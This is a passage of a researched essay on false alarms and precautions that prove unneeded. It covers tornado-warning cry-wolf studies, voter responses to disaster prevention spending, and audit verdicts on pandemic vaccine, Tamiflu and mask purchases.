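After a tornado misses them, people may pay less attention to the next warning, even if they feel grateful. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It differs from outcome bias because someone can approve of the last warning and still trust the next one less.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). After they controlled for other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms, because the benefit of either change would be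 about as large as the harm.

Casualty records do not show whether people ignored the warnings, so for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of each storm what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. The estimated odds of acting fell by about 18% for each 10-percentage-point increase in the ratio.

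But the same people did not know how often their local warnings were wrong. About 65% of them rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although officially more than half of warnings were false alarms in most areas. Their impressions were not related to the official ratio once the researchers controlled for other factors, and did not predict what they did. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest cry-wolf explanation, in which people notice false alarms, lose trust in warnings and stop acting on them. People may respond to experience without keeping count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some way that the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

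Lim and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking shelter or gathering supplies. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. About 58% of respondents agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, though 44% also said it made them more critical of those warnings.

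This survey was poorly suited to detecting a cry-wolf effect. The average false-alarm ratio in participants' counties was about 87%, and around 30% of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false, so there were few people with reliable warnings to compare them with. The ratios were also rough, because a typical county had only about 13 warnings in five years, and one extra tornado could change its ratio by 8 points. Rough measurements tend to make a real effect look smaller.

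Hurricanes provide a more favourable example. In 1996, the South Carolina coast was evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Dow (1998), presenting a study written with the geographer Susan Cutter, described it as a test of "crying wolf", or whether the needless evacuation for Bertha had destroyed trust and made people reluctant to leave for Fran. The earlier evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions, according to a later summary by the risk researcher Robin Dillon in *Close encounters*.

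In a laboratory, researchers can control the number of false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had participants decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads or risk leaving them untreated, after seeing a temperature forecast and advice from a computer aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and found a statistically significant cry-wolf effect of moderate size. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that reducing false alarms would not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions can be true if only a large change in the number of false alarms noticeably affects behaviour.

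The type of false alarm probably explains much of the disagreement. Bertha was a real hurricane that struck the neighbouring state, so the people who had left could see what they had avoided. They had also experienced one recent false alarm, not dozens, and they could follow Fran's approach for days before deciding whether to leave. A tornado warning gives people only minutes to act, and they may never see any sign of the tornado.

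False alarms are harder to excuse when they come from faulty equipment than when they come from an uncertain forecast. In Carnation, a small town downstream of a dam in Washington State, equipment faults have repeatedly set off the evacuation alarm. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew this was probably the wrong decision. The residents had good reason to doubt the siren, but this is only one town.

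People do distinguish between these cases. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, more than 80% described a predicted event that did not happen. Over three quarters of that group also said, without being asked, whether they thought such a warning was justified. Some described a reasonable response to a threat that changed course, while others described misinformation or lies. About 2% of all respondents said there was no such thing as a false tornado alarm.

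Lim and colleagues describe a study by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and undetected tornadoes lowered confidence in the National Weather Service. A forecaster who issues fewer warnings to protect the service's reputation may therefore damage it by missing tornadoes.

### How people interpret a near miss

When no disaster occurs, people can become more or less careful, depending on how they explain the outcome. Dillon, who has studied this with Catherine Tinsley and others, defines a near miss as an event in which someone had good reason to expect a disaster and escaped it by chance. For example, a hurricane may weaken just before it reaches a city, or a row of trees may happen to stop a mudslide above a house.

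A homeowner whose house survives a mudslide may conclude that the house can withstand mudslides, which Dillon calls a "resilient" near miss, or that the mudslide almost destroyed it, which Dillon calls a "vulnerable" one. In Dillon's research, people with the resilient interpretation in mind were less likely to protect themselves against the next hazard than people with the vulnerable one. Information about the harm that nearly happened could counteract the false reassurance.

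Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels without changing how likely people think it is. If so, publishing a more accurate probability may not be enough to correct the reassurance people take from a near miss. Two neighbours could agree that a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting their town and still prepare differently, because one remembers the last storm as a narrow escape and the other as a pleasant weekend inland.

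An official can defend a precaution that seemed unnecessary by explaining how high the river rose, how close the storm came, or which component failed in a test. Officials have a motive to exaggerate, though, so a river gauge reading is more convincing than an assurance that things could have been worse.

### Whether probabilities and reasons preserve trust

Being honest about uncertainty before the event can protect trust. If a forecaster only tells a town to take shelter and no tornado arrives, residents may conclude that the forecaster was wrong. If the forecaster puts the chance at 25%, residents should expect three false alarms in every four warnings, which is about the actual rate in the United States. A day without a tornado is then consistent with the forecast.

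Experiments give this idea some support. According to InsuranceNewsNet, LeClerc and Joslyn's participants responded best to warnings that included a probability. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* tested forecasts in a game where players decided whether to pay for protection against a possible loss. More players protected themselves when given a probability than when given only a recommendation. The recommendation sounded certain, so false alarms did more damage to its credibility. A forecast with both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

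A follow-up study tested whether an explanation could replace the numbers. Players learned how the forecaster used the level of risk to decide when to recommend protection, but did not see the risk itself. The researchers found little evidence that this worked. A player who knows only the general method cannot tell whether today's risk is 15% or 80%, and has no figure to compare with the record afterwards.

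People can lose trust in a forecast after a false alarm even when it was given as a probability. *Weathering Climate Change* describes experimental games in which farmers used probabilistic weather forecasts. After false alarms, the farmers considered the forecasts less accurate and did worse in later rounds. They were also willing to pay less for a real forecasting service. This reaction is somewhat reasonable, since a dry week after a 70% forecast of rain is slight evidence that the figure was too high.

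## Whether voters reward or punish spending on prevention

Unlike the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, who rated one decision and knew the facts behind it, voters judge everything a government has done with a single vote and may not know that it spent anything on prevention. The best-known evidence on how voters treat such spending comes from the United States, where *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county.

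### Relief won votes and preparedness did not

Healy and Malhotra sorted federal programmes into relief and preparedness. Relief was money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops or grants for clearing debris. Preparedness was money spent beforehand, for example on flood-control works and emergency planning. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before an election. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year.

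They then tested whether the president's party did better in counties where spending had risen, controlling for each county's permanent features, the national result in each election, recent disaster damage and the party's previous vote share. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief.

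Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the party's vote share. The estimate for the same rise in preparedness spending was slightly negative, with a margin of error that ran from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.1. That range rules out a reward close to the one for relief, but it doesn't show that voters punished preparedness.

The relief figure may be somewhat too high. Presidents sent a county about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote their party had won there in the previous election. Healy and Malhotra controlled for past votes, but they could not control for where an administration privately expected to gain votes.

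Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters may have ignored it either because it came before the disaster or because so little of it was paid to them directly. Healy and Malhotra's remark that "voters seem interested only in the cure" goes further than their data, since voters didn't reward collective relief either.

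### How much a preparedness dollar saved

A missing reward is a problem only if the spending was worthwhile. One town can learn very little about its levee from a quiet year, but a comparison of thousands of counties over several elections is more informative. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. They converted this into dollars as follows:

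- Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% more would cost $6.7 million.
- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and 0.105% of that is $49.4 million.
- Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within one four-year cycle.

Flood defences last longer than four years, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that the defences lose 6% of their effectiveness each year. Together these reduce the value of a saving by a factor of about 1.48 for every four years, which gives

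7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … ≈ $15.

Other researchers often repeat the $15, but it is a rough figure. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone would allow a total between about $3 and $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar will save less if governments do the most urgent work first. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief, puts experts' estimates at $4 to $15. Every figure in these ranges is more than the dollar spent, so the voters' indifference probably cost the public money.

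### Why voters might not respond

When election returns show no reward for spending on prevention, they can't establish the reason. Voters might dislike prevention, never hear about it, or be unable to tell who paid for it. Some might also reward it while others punish it, leaving an average effect of zero.

Healy and Malhotra tested some of these explanations, including that voters might not know whom to credit when one president begins a levee and the next finishes it. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term earned no votes either. Voters also did not reward governors for the federal money spent in their states.

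Voters may not have noticed the spending, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Excluding firefighting grants, which were mostly a response to terrorism, preparedness spending never exceeded $1.59 per resident over three years. Larger projects did no better with voters than small ones, but Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, and a large drainage scheme can get less attention than a small one that is well publicized.

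Project Impact, a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) programme of the late 1990s, did seek attention. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought in local businesses and community leaders. The change in vote share from 1996 to 2000 for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9% higher in Project Impact counties than elsewhere. FEMA chose the communities, however, so they may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people later credited it with limiting the damage.

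### What people say they want

Most Americans say they favor disaster prevention when surveys ask about it directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. Asked which kind of spending the government should put first, 69% of the first group chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Strong majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support for spending more on it was weaker in these groups, at close to half.

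People often support an appealing policy until they hear its cost, so the researchers included the cost in a question about voting. Respondents imagined a governor running for re-election who had "increased taxes and cut other government programs" to spend more on prevention. They also rated a governor who had avoided the taxes and cuts by not increasing prevention spending, and a similar pair of governors for relief spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

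People seem to have held these opinions before the survey. Before the researchers mentioned prevention or relief, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. Reading arguments for relief reduced support for putting prevention first only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The survey's wording may still have made prevention more appealing. It defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes the spending works. A voter judging a real budget would have to decide whether the spending would work.

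Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. The median respondent gave preparedness 48%. Bechtel and Mannino, who set out to explain opposition to long-term investment, stress that this is below half. Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence of public support, because it is far above the government's actual share. The second reading is more convincing, since by Bechtel and Mannino's count federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. But an answer near 50% may also come from people who have no strong view and split the money evenly.

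In Bechtel and Mannino's study, living through a disaster apparently didn't change people's minds. People who said a disaster had affected their household gave preparedness no more money than other people did, and neither did those in counties with more recorded damage or injuries. Information had a modest effect. Some respondents read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave preparedness about $5 million more than the control group's average of $44 million. Such a small increase in response to such a large claimed saving suggests that many people either doubted the claim or had other reasons for their choice.

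A second question described a dam that would reduce flood damage by $20 million on a river that floods once every ten years, an expected saving of $2 million a year. The researchers randomly set the price at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Even at $14 million, the dam would repay its cost in about seven years on average, ignoring interest, so someone applying the cost test would probably approve it at any of the three prices. Most people leaned towards the dam, but its price had little effect on their support. Average support was about 63 out of 100 at $14 million and only 5 points higher at $2 million.

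*Prevention or relief?* (2026), an experiment at Stony Brook University, tested whether victims' behaviour affects support for prevention and relief. Participants read about a fictional community facing floods and rated either a prevention policy or a relief policy. They did not favour relief overall, and they preferred prevention when the residents were uncooperative. In Kim's poster *Prevention or Relief?*, which appears to describe an earlier version with 397 online participants, the uncooperative residents vowed to defy evacuation orders. The governor wanted to raise $80 million, about $100 per taxpayer, either to build a drainage canal before the flood or to restore the town after it. Whether victims deserve help seems to matter less to people when the money would prevent flood damage than when it would pay for relief.

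Distrust of politicians could still reduce support for prevention, because it is hard to check whether the money was needed. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a real-money laboratory experiment on how voters lose trust when leaders can profit from the policies they support. Respondents to Gilens and colleagues' survey saw the risk of corruption as a fairly weak reason to prefer relief to prevention. These findings are compatible because the survey's questions were about prevention in general and did not name a politician who stood to gain.

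### What legislators believe about voters

If the public likes prevention, politicians may be neglecting it by mistake. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Both groups were open to spending more on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues' summary of the study, members of the public who learned what their state spent on preparedness and relief wanted it to spend about six times as much on each.

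Legislators also told Anderson and colleagues that they respond less to attentive voters' views on preparedness than to those voters' views on relief. Accurate polls would not necessarily change this, because legislators can misjudge what voters want and still be right about what wins votes. The 2035 Initiative brief states that legislators would improve their chances of re-election by backing preparedness, but Healy and Malhotra found no such benefit for presidents.

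Criticism after disasters may also have led officials to favour relief over preparedness. FEMA staff told Healy and Malhotra that the agency turned towards relief partly because critics of its response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on its failures to help victims. Between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, federal relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per resident, while preparedness spending, again excluding the firefighting grants, fell from $1.41 to $0.53.

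But publicity can make officials more willing to pay for prevention, at least after a disaster has happened. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told some local officials that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that needed a substantial tax increase.

### Whether the elections contradict the surveys

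The survey and election results conflict less than they seem to. Researchers told survey respondents exactly what a governor had spent and what it had cost, but voters in the elections had to find this out for themselves, and most probably never did. People can want prevention and still not reward a president for flood-control work they have never heard of.

Ballot measures are a useful intermediate case because voters are spending real money and can see on the ballot what it is for. Gilens and colleagues found 12 American state measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Legislatures put 11 of them before voters at general elections, and nine of those 11 passed (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. With one more defeat, the rate would have been 73%, so preparedness measures were about as popular as others. Legislatures also choose when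 to hold these votes, sometimes just after a disaster.

California's Proposition 1E shows how timing affects support for prevention. It raised $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly for levees in the Central Valley, and passed in 2006 with 64% of the vote. Experts had called the levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Hurricane Katrina, which supporters cited in their ballot argument. Self-interest can't explain why 67% voted in favour in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly.

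Ballot measures don't fully show whether voters reward politicians for prevention, because approving a project is different from re-electing whoever proposed it. A farmer who receives a relief payment may vote on that alone, while someone who mildly approves of levees votes on taxes, abortion or party loyalty. The surveys can't measure well how disaster spending competes with other issues, because respondents in the imaginary governor's race knew little about the candidate except disaster spending and whether they had supported the candidate before. The 9.9-point gain shows which policy people prefer, but it wouldn't reliably predict the result of a real election.

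### Judging prevention after the event

Most of these surveys ask about prevention before anyone knows the result, but Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked about it afterwards. In 2018, 810 people in 36 villages in flood-prone southern Malawi chose between pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament who had dealt with a recent flood. Hartmann varied the candidates' records at random to measure how much each part of a record changed a candidate's chance of being chosen.

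| The candidate's record | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worked hard on a preparedness plan | +5 |
| Attended meetings to coordinate relief | +9 |
| Had a good plan that limited the damage | +11 |
| Donated money to the village | +12 |
| Visited the disaster site | +16 |
| Had a conviction for embezzling aid | −24 |

Villagers rewarded work on relief more than work on preparedness, but when a plan had limited the damage, they valued it about as much as a donation. Hartmann concludes that voters like effective prevention but think that work on it is less likely to succeed than work on relief. This would explain why people support prevention in surveys that assume it works but don't reward budgets for prevention that may not work. Hartmann had not registered this hypothesis in advance, and inferred people's expectations from their choices instead of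 asking about them. The results gave no sign that fear of corruption caused these doubts.

The villagers rewarded candidates for a successful plan just as much when the candidates had put little work into it. This resembles outcome bias, but Hartmann's wording combined the plan's result with its high quality, so the villagers may have been rewarding a good plan and not just a lucky one. Real voters in Brazil seem to have behaved similarly. According to Hartmann, a study of droughts there found that they rewarded the president's party for both relief and preparedness, although the reward for relief was larger and more reliable.

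In all of these studies, prevention had a chance to prove useful. Hartmann's villagers knew that a flood had come. Kim's participants read that the river "will" rise and cause at least $100 million of damage, so the canal could not turn out to be unnecessary. Gilens and colleagues told respondents that an imaginary governor had raised taxes for prevention, but not whether a disaster followed. In 95% of the cases Healy and Malhotra studied, the county had suffered at least one natural event that caused $50,000 or more of damage in the previous three years.

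Limited evidence suggests that support for prevention falls during quiet periods. Between 2021 and 2023, as the Covid-19 pandemic receded, support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, while support for spending more on relief fell by 3.0 points. Gilens and colleagues still found a strong preference for prevention in 2023. Healy and Malhotra report a much steeper decline in New Orleans, where 30% of residents named flood defences among their top two rebuilding priorities in 2006 and only 2% named them as their top concern in 2008. The true decline was probably smaller, because the 2006 question let people choose two priorities and the 2008 figure counted only one.

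Short, who co-wrote the survey, tells officials they are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. If no disaster comes, however, voters may disagree about whether the spending was wasteful. The students who approved of a needless X-ray might also approve of a needless levee, but they didn't have to pay for the X-ray, as taxpayers would for a levee. Hartmann's experiment could test how voters judge such spending by adding a candidate who raised taxes for a good flood plan and then served a term without a flood.

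## How auditors and parliaments judged pandemic purchases that went unused

Governments spent heavily on the 2009 influenza pandemic, which turned out to be mild, and the studies of voters lack a case of this kind. Reviewers could read the plans, forecasts and contracts behind the spending, which few voters see, but they still reached very different verdicts.

Hine (2010), in *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, set out what British ministers knew at each stage. Governments had been preparing since late 2003, when a new bird flu virus, H5N1, led the World Health Organization (WHO) to warn of a pandemic. The virus that arrived in April 2009 was instead H1N1, or "swine flu". The first reports from Mexico were alarming, with 149 deaths among 878 cases, although tests had linked only 18 of the deaths to the virus. Cases elsewhere soon looked milder, but on 5 May Britain's scientific advisers still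 knew too little to conclude that the illness would stay mild. Three days later they recommended buying vaccine immediately.

By March 2010 swine flu had killed 457 people in Britain. About 800,000 had fallen ill, so roughly 1 in 1,750 of them died, compared with about 1 in 50 in the 1918 pandemic.

### Opposite verdicts on the swine flu response

The harshest verdict came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members sit in national parliaments across Europe. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the Assembly condemned "the waste of large sums of public money" and said the WHO had "vastly overestimated" the danger at the outset. It passed the resolution by 60 votes to 1, according to CIDRAP News' *Council of Europe affirms critique of WHO's pandemic response* (2010).

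The resolution gives no figure for the waste and doesn't compare costs with expected benefits. It also doesn't identify any forecast that was unreasonable when experts made it, so the charge of overestimation seems to rest on the mild result. The Assembly's criticism of the process was better founded, because the WHO's refusal to publish the names and outside interests of its emergency advisers would have been a fault even in a severe pandemic. The Assembly wanted health authorities to publish every adviser's declaration of interests and to keep people with conflicts of interest out of sensitive decisions. It made no recommendation about how much vaccine or medicine governments should buy.

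The WHO denied that drug companies had improperly influenced its decisions. It also denied changing its definition of a pandemic to make the declaration easier, noting that the last revision dated from February 2009, two months before the virus emerged. It had already commissioned a review by a panel of independent experts, with a final report due in 2011.

A week after the Assembly's vote, Hine, a physician, judged the British response "proportionate and effective". The health ministers of the four UK nations had asked her to review their strategic decisions. She received more than 700 documents and interviewed almost 100 people, and she promised to "use hindsight sparingly".

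The response cost £1.2 billion. According to Williams (2010), who reported on the review for a public finance magazine, £655 million of this went on preparations before the virus appeared, such as stockpiles and advance deals with vaccine makers. Ministers spent the other £587 million during the outbreak. They therefore spent more than half of the money before they could know how severe the pandemic would be, and the fact that it was mild is weak evidence that they should have bought less protection.

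To assess value for money, Hine asked for an economic review of the business cases that officials had written beforehand. The officials had valued each life saved at £1.6 million, added the hospital costs and lost work that each measure would prevent, and compared the total with the measure's price. The expected benefits were generally much larger than the costs, but mainly because the planners had allowed for a severe outbreak with many deaths. Hine accepted that the actual benefits were smaller, and that nobody could know how many deaths the medicines and vaccines had prevented. She still found a strong case for the spending, because ministers had to decide before they knew how dangerous the virus was.

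At her figure for the value of a life, and counting only deaths, the programme would have to save about 780 lives to repay its £1.2 billion. It is doubtful that it saved so many from a virus that killed 457 people. But suppose, as an invented example, that a severe pandemic would kill 100,000 people in Britain and the preparations would save a tenth of them. Those 10,000 lives would be worth £16 billion, so the spending would be worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic while the preparations lasted was above about 8%.

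Hine's verdict should be treated with some caution, because ministers had commissioned the review of their own decisions and many of her witnesses had taken part in the response. But an election had brought in a new government by the time she reported, and she did criticise how ministers and officials had reasoned. She wrote that people in an emergency tend to assume the worst case and pay to prepare for it. She wanted ministers to choose consciously between doing this and planning for the most likely outcome while watching for signs that they were wrong.

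She also criticised the planners' "reasonable worst case", which combined a bad but plausible value for every feature of the disease. If three independent features each have a 1 in 20 chance of being that bad, the chance of all three together is 1 in 8,000. A government that prepares for such a combination may think its caution is moderate when it is extreme.

### Vaccine contracts without an exit

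Hine's criticism of the vaccine contracts involved the most money. Britain had arranged to buy up to 132 million doses, enough to give everyone two, but one dose turned out to be sufficient. The government could cancel part of its order with one supplier, Baxter Healthcare, but the other, GlaxoSmithKline, had refused to accept a break clause. Hine recommended that future contracts leave the final quantity open.

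France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, made a similar complaint but judged the French campaign much less favorably. The court put the campaign's cost at €662.6 million, including €382.7 million for vaccines, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The health minister had announced a cost of €510 million. Only 5.4 million people were vaccinated, and 20 million unused doses were about to expire.

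The court calculated a cost of €110 for each person vaccinated, although its own totals give about €123. Either figure depends heavily on turnout, which officials could not have known when they placed the orders. If twice as many people had been vaccinated, the same vaccine contracts would have cost half as much per person.

The court mainly argued that, because the situation was uncertain, the government should have negotiated flexible contracts and prepared fallback plans. Officials usually cite uncertainty to defend having bought too much, but the court was right that it is also a reason to pay for the right to cancel. Suppose a government orders 100 million doses at €6 each, with an even chance that half of them will prove surplus. The right to cancel half the order would save €300 million if they did, so it is worth up to €150 million in advance. A supplier may refuse to sell that right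 during a worldwide rush, as GlaxoSmithKline did in Britain, so governments have reason to negotiate it before an emergency.

The court also criticised the government for running the campaign through special vaccination centres and an inefficient voucher system instead of relying on hospitals and family doctors. France's stock of protective masks went into a long decline after these criticisms.

### Tamiflu and the £74 million storage loss

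Britain's largest stockpile from this period was of Tamiflu, an antiviral medicine for influenza. The Department of Health bought nearly 40 million units for £424 million between 2006–07 and 2012–13. Members of Parliament worried that the manufacturer had not published all its trials and that the medicine might not work. They wrote to the National Audit Office, which replied in *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013).

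Experts agreed that Tamiflu shortens the illness if patients take it promptly. They disagreed about whether it prevents the serious complications that lead to hospital admissions and deaths, which matter most in a severe pandemic. A Cabinet Office review of the research found no published evidence that antivirals reduced deaths. The government's scientific advisers still recommended assuming, partly because of unpublished evidence, that antivirals would cut admissions and deaths by 40–50%. The department built its business case on that assumption and estimated a net benefit of about £32 billion a year in the worst case.

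In the cost test, this assumption determines how much the stockpile lowers the expected loss. If Tamiflu only shortens the illness, a stockpile can do little to prevent deaths, the benefit that justifies most of its price. The mildness of swine flu was irrelevant to whether Tamiflu prevents deaths, and the auditors didn't use it against the department.

The National Audit Office concluded that the Tamiflu stockpile was probably justified even on more cautious estimates of the medicine's effect, though it did not test effectiveness itself. It considered a stock large enough for anywhere from 25% to 50% of the population good value. The department's model showed only small benefits from going above 25%, because it assumed that doctors would treat the people most at risk first. The department doubted that doctors could ration the medicine this way in practice, and thought the public would expect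 treatment for everyone who fell ill.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee was more critical. In *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014), it concluded that the case for the current stockpile level rested on "judgement rather than on evidence". It asked the department to review that level before spending another £49 million to keep enough for half the population. It also wanted the department to compare other countries' stocks and consider that the patent would expire in 2016. This is compatible with the auditors' conclusion, because covering the first 25% of the population can be an excellent purchase even if covering the next 25% is a poor one.

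Between 2009–10 and 2012–13 patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu and the department wrote off 10 million. The auditors regarded some write-offs as inevitable, because pandemics are rare and medicines expire. But 6.5 million of the units written off, worth £74 million, were ones the health service had sent out during the pandemic. The health service could not prove it had stored them below 25°C, so the department had to discard them whether or not they had spoiled.

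The storage failure that led to the loss of those 6.5 million units was a separate problem from the uncertainty over whether Tamiflu prevents deaths. In a severe pandemic, the storage failure might have gone unnoticed, because patients would have used more of the medicine and the health service would have had less to take back. The department's own review also found that many patients may have received Tamiflu too late for it to help, another fault of execution that changing the size of the stockpile could not have fixed.

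The five verdicts on spending before and during the 2009 pandemic used different evidence and led to different remedies.

| Who judged | What they examined | What they relied on most | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe | How the WHO and European authorities handled the pandemic | The mild result, and secrecy about advisers | Published interests and open decisions |
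| Hine | Britain's strategic decisions | The reasoning at the time | Continued preparation, with flexible contracts |
| Cour des comptes, as reported by Le Quotidien du Médecin | France's vaccination campaign | The contracts and their execution, with low turnout as evidence | Fallback plans, and more use of hospitals and family doctors |
| National Audit Office | The licensing and stockpiling of Tamiflu | The reasoning, with storage treated separately | More research on benefits, and better storage |
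| Public Accounts Committee | Tamiflu and access to drug trials | The strength of the evidence | Full trial results, and a review of the stock level |

### Germany's surplus masks

Because Covid-19 was not mild, German critics of pandemic spending disputed how much the government had bought, not whether the danger had been real. The federal health ministry, then under Jens Spahn, bought 5.8 billion masks for €5.9 billion. By August 2025 it had distributed 1.7 billion in Germany and donated 400 million abroad. It had destroyed more than half of the total and planned to destroy several hundred million more.

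These figures come from *Beschaffung (medizinisches Material, Impfstoffe) und Versorgungssicherheit* (2025), a report by Germany's federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) to a parliamentary commission on the pandemic. The auditors called the purchases a massive over-procurement. Storage, testing, disposal, consultants and lawyers had cost another €517 million by the end of 2024, and about 100 lawsuits over the masks were still before the courts, with €2.3 billion at stake.

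The auditors credited the ministry with averting a shortage in hospitals and doctors' practices by delivering 123 million respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter the air) and 300 million surgical masks by 1 July 2020. But they criticized it for ignoring its own estimate of what the country needed. Officials had updated this estimate several times in March and April 2020, finally putting the need for imports at 75 million respirators and 200 million surgical masks over three months. They expected German factories or a recovering market to supply later needs. The ministry received about 2.6 billion masks, mostly imports, from its short-term purchases alone, more than nine times the estimate.

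The estimate looks too low, because by 1 July the ministry had delivered 423 million masks, about 50% more than the 275 million its officials had planned for. Some extra orders were therefore sensible, but the 2.6 billion was still about six times what the ministry delivered in that period.

Part of the surplus came from an unusual "open house" procedure. On 27 March 2020 the ministry offered to buy masks from any supplier who could deliver by the end of April, at €4.50 for a respirator and €0.60 for a surgical mask, and it could not legally limit the quantity. Hundreds of offers used up the planned €500 million within days, and the ministry brought the deadline forward to 8 April. But the auditors found that the largest quantities and the most expensive masks came from separate contracts, which the ministry kept signing into May. By then it knew how many suppliers had made offers, and it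 had also ordered masks from German factories.

The cost test shows why those dates matter. If a mask costs €1 and would prevent €20 of harm in a shortage, it is worth buying when the chance of needing it is above 5%. A buyer who follows this rule will usually end up with many unused masks, because the last ones bought have only a 1 in 20 chance of being useful. Unused masks alone therefore don't prove that the buyer made a mistake. But each new contract lowers the chance that the country will need the next one, so the buyer has to repeat the calculation before every large order.

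The auditors found no sign that the ministry had done this. Some single contracts were large enough to meet the whole estimated need, yet the files contained no specific reason for signing them. Consultants wrote the justifications afterwards, starting in autumn 2020, and used identical wording to describe every purchase as urgent. Officials had kept no minutes of regular meetings with contractors, and they compiled some of the files from emails and shared drives only a day before the auditors visited.

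Good records are harder to keep in an emergency, but other German agencies kept them. Annette Lehnigk-Emden, head of the armed forces' procurement office, told the parliamentary commission on 15 December 2025 that her staff had fully documented their purchases, even while hair-extension salons were offering to sell them masks (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 12. Sitzung*, 2025). Spahn replied that her office's contracts had produced no prompt deliveries. The health ministry reported that the office had ordered about 10 million respirators by late March 2020 but had only 60,000 in its depots. The slow deliveries were a good reason to use more suppliers and order more than the country needed, but they do not explain the missing minutes.

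### Whether the German auditors relied on hindsight

Both sides say they are judging the purchases by what people knew in 2020. The health ministry's defence is in the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Bericht des Bundesministeriums für Gesundheit über die Gründe für die massive Überbeschaffung* (2025), a set of papers the finance ministry sent to parliament's budget committee. The health ministry maintained that it had not bought too much from the perspective of the time. It regarded the estimate of 275 million masks as an incomplete collection of early requests, and pointed instead to a scenario dated 11 March 2020 that covered the whole health sector for a year.

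That calculation assumed that 5.7 million employees would need masks for 250 working days, with a third of them using two respirators a day and the rest four surgical masks a day. They would need roughly 0.9 billion respirators and 3.8 billion surgical masks, or 4.7 billion in total. Including its later German orders, the ministry bought 1.7 billion respirators, almost twice as many as the scenario required, though some of the imports were too poor in quality to use.

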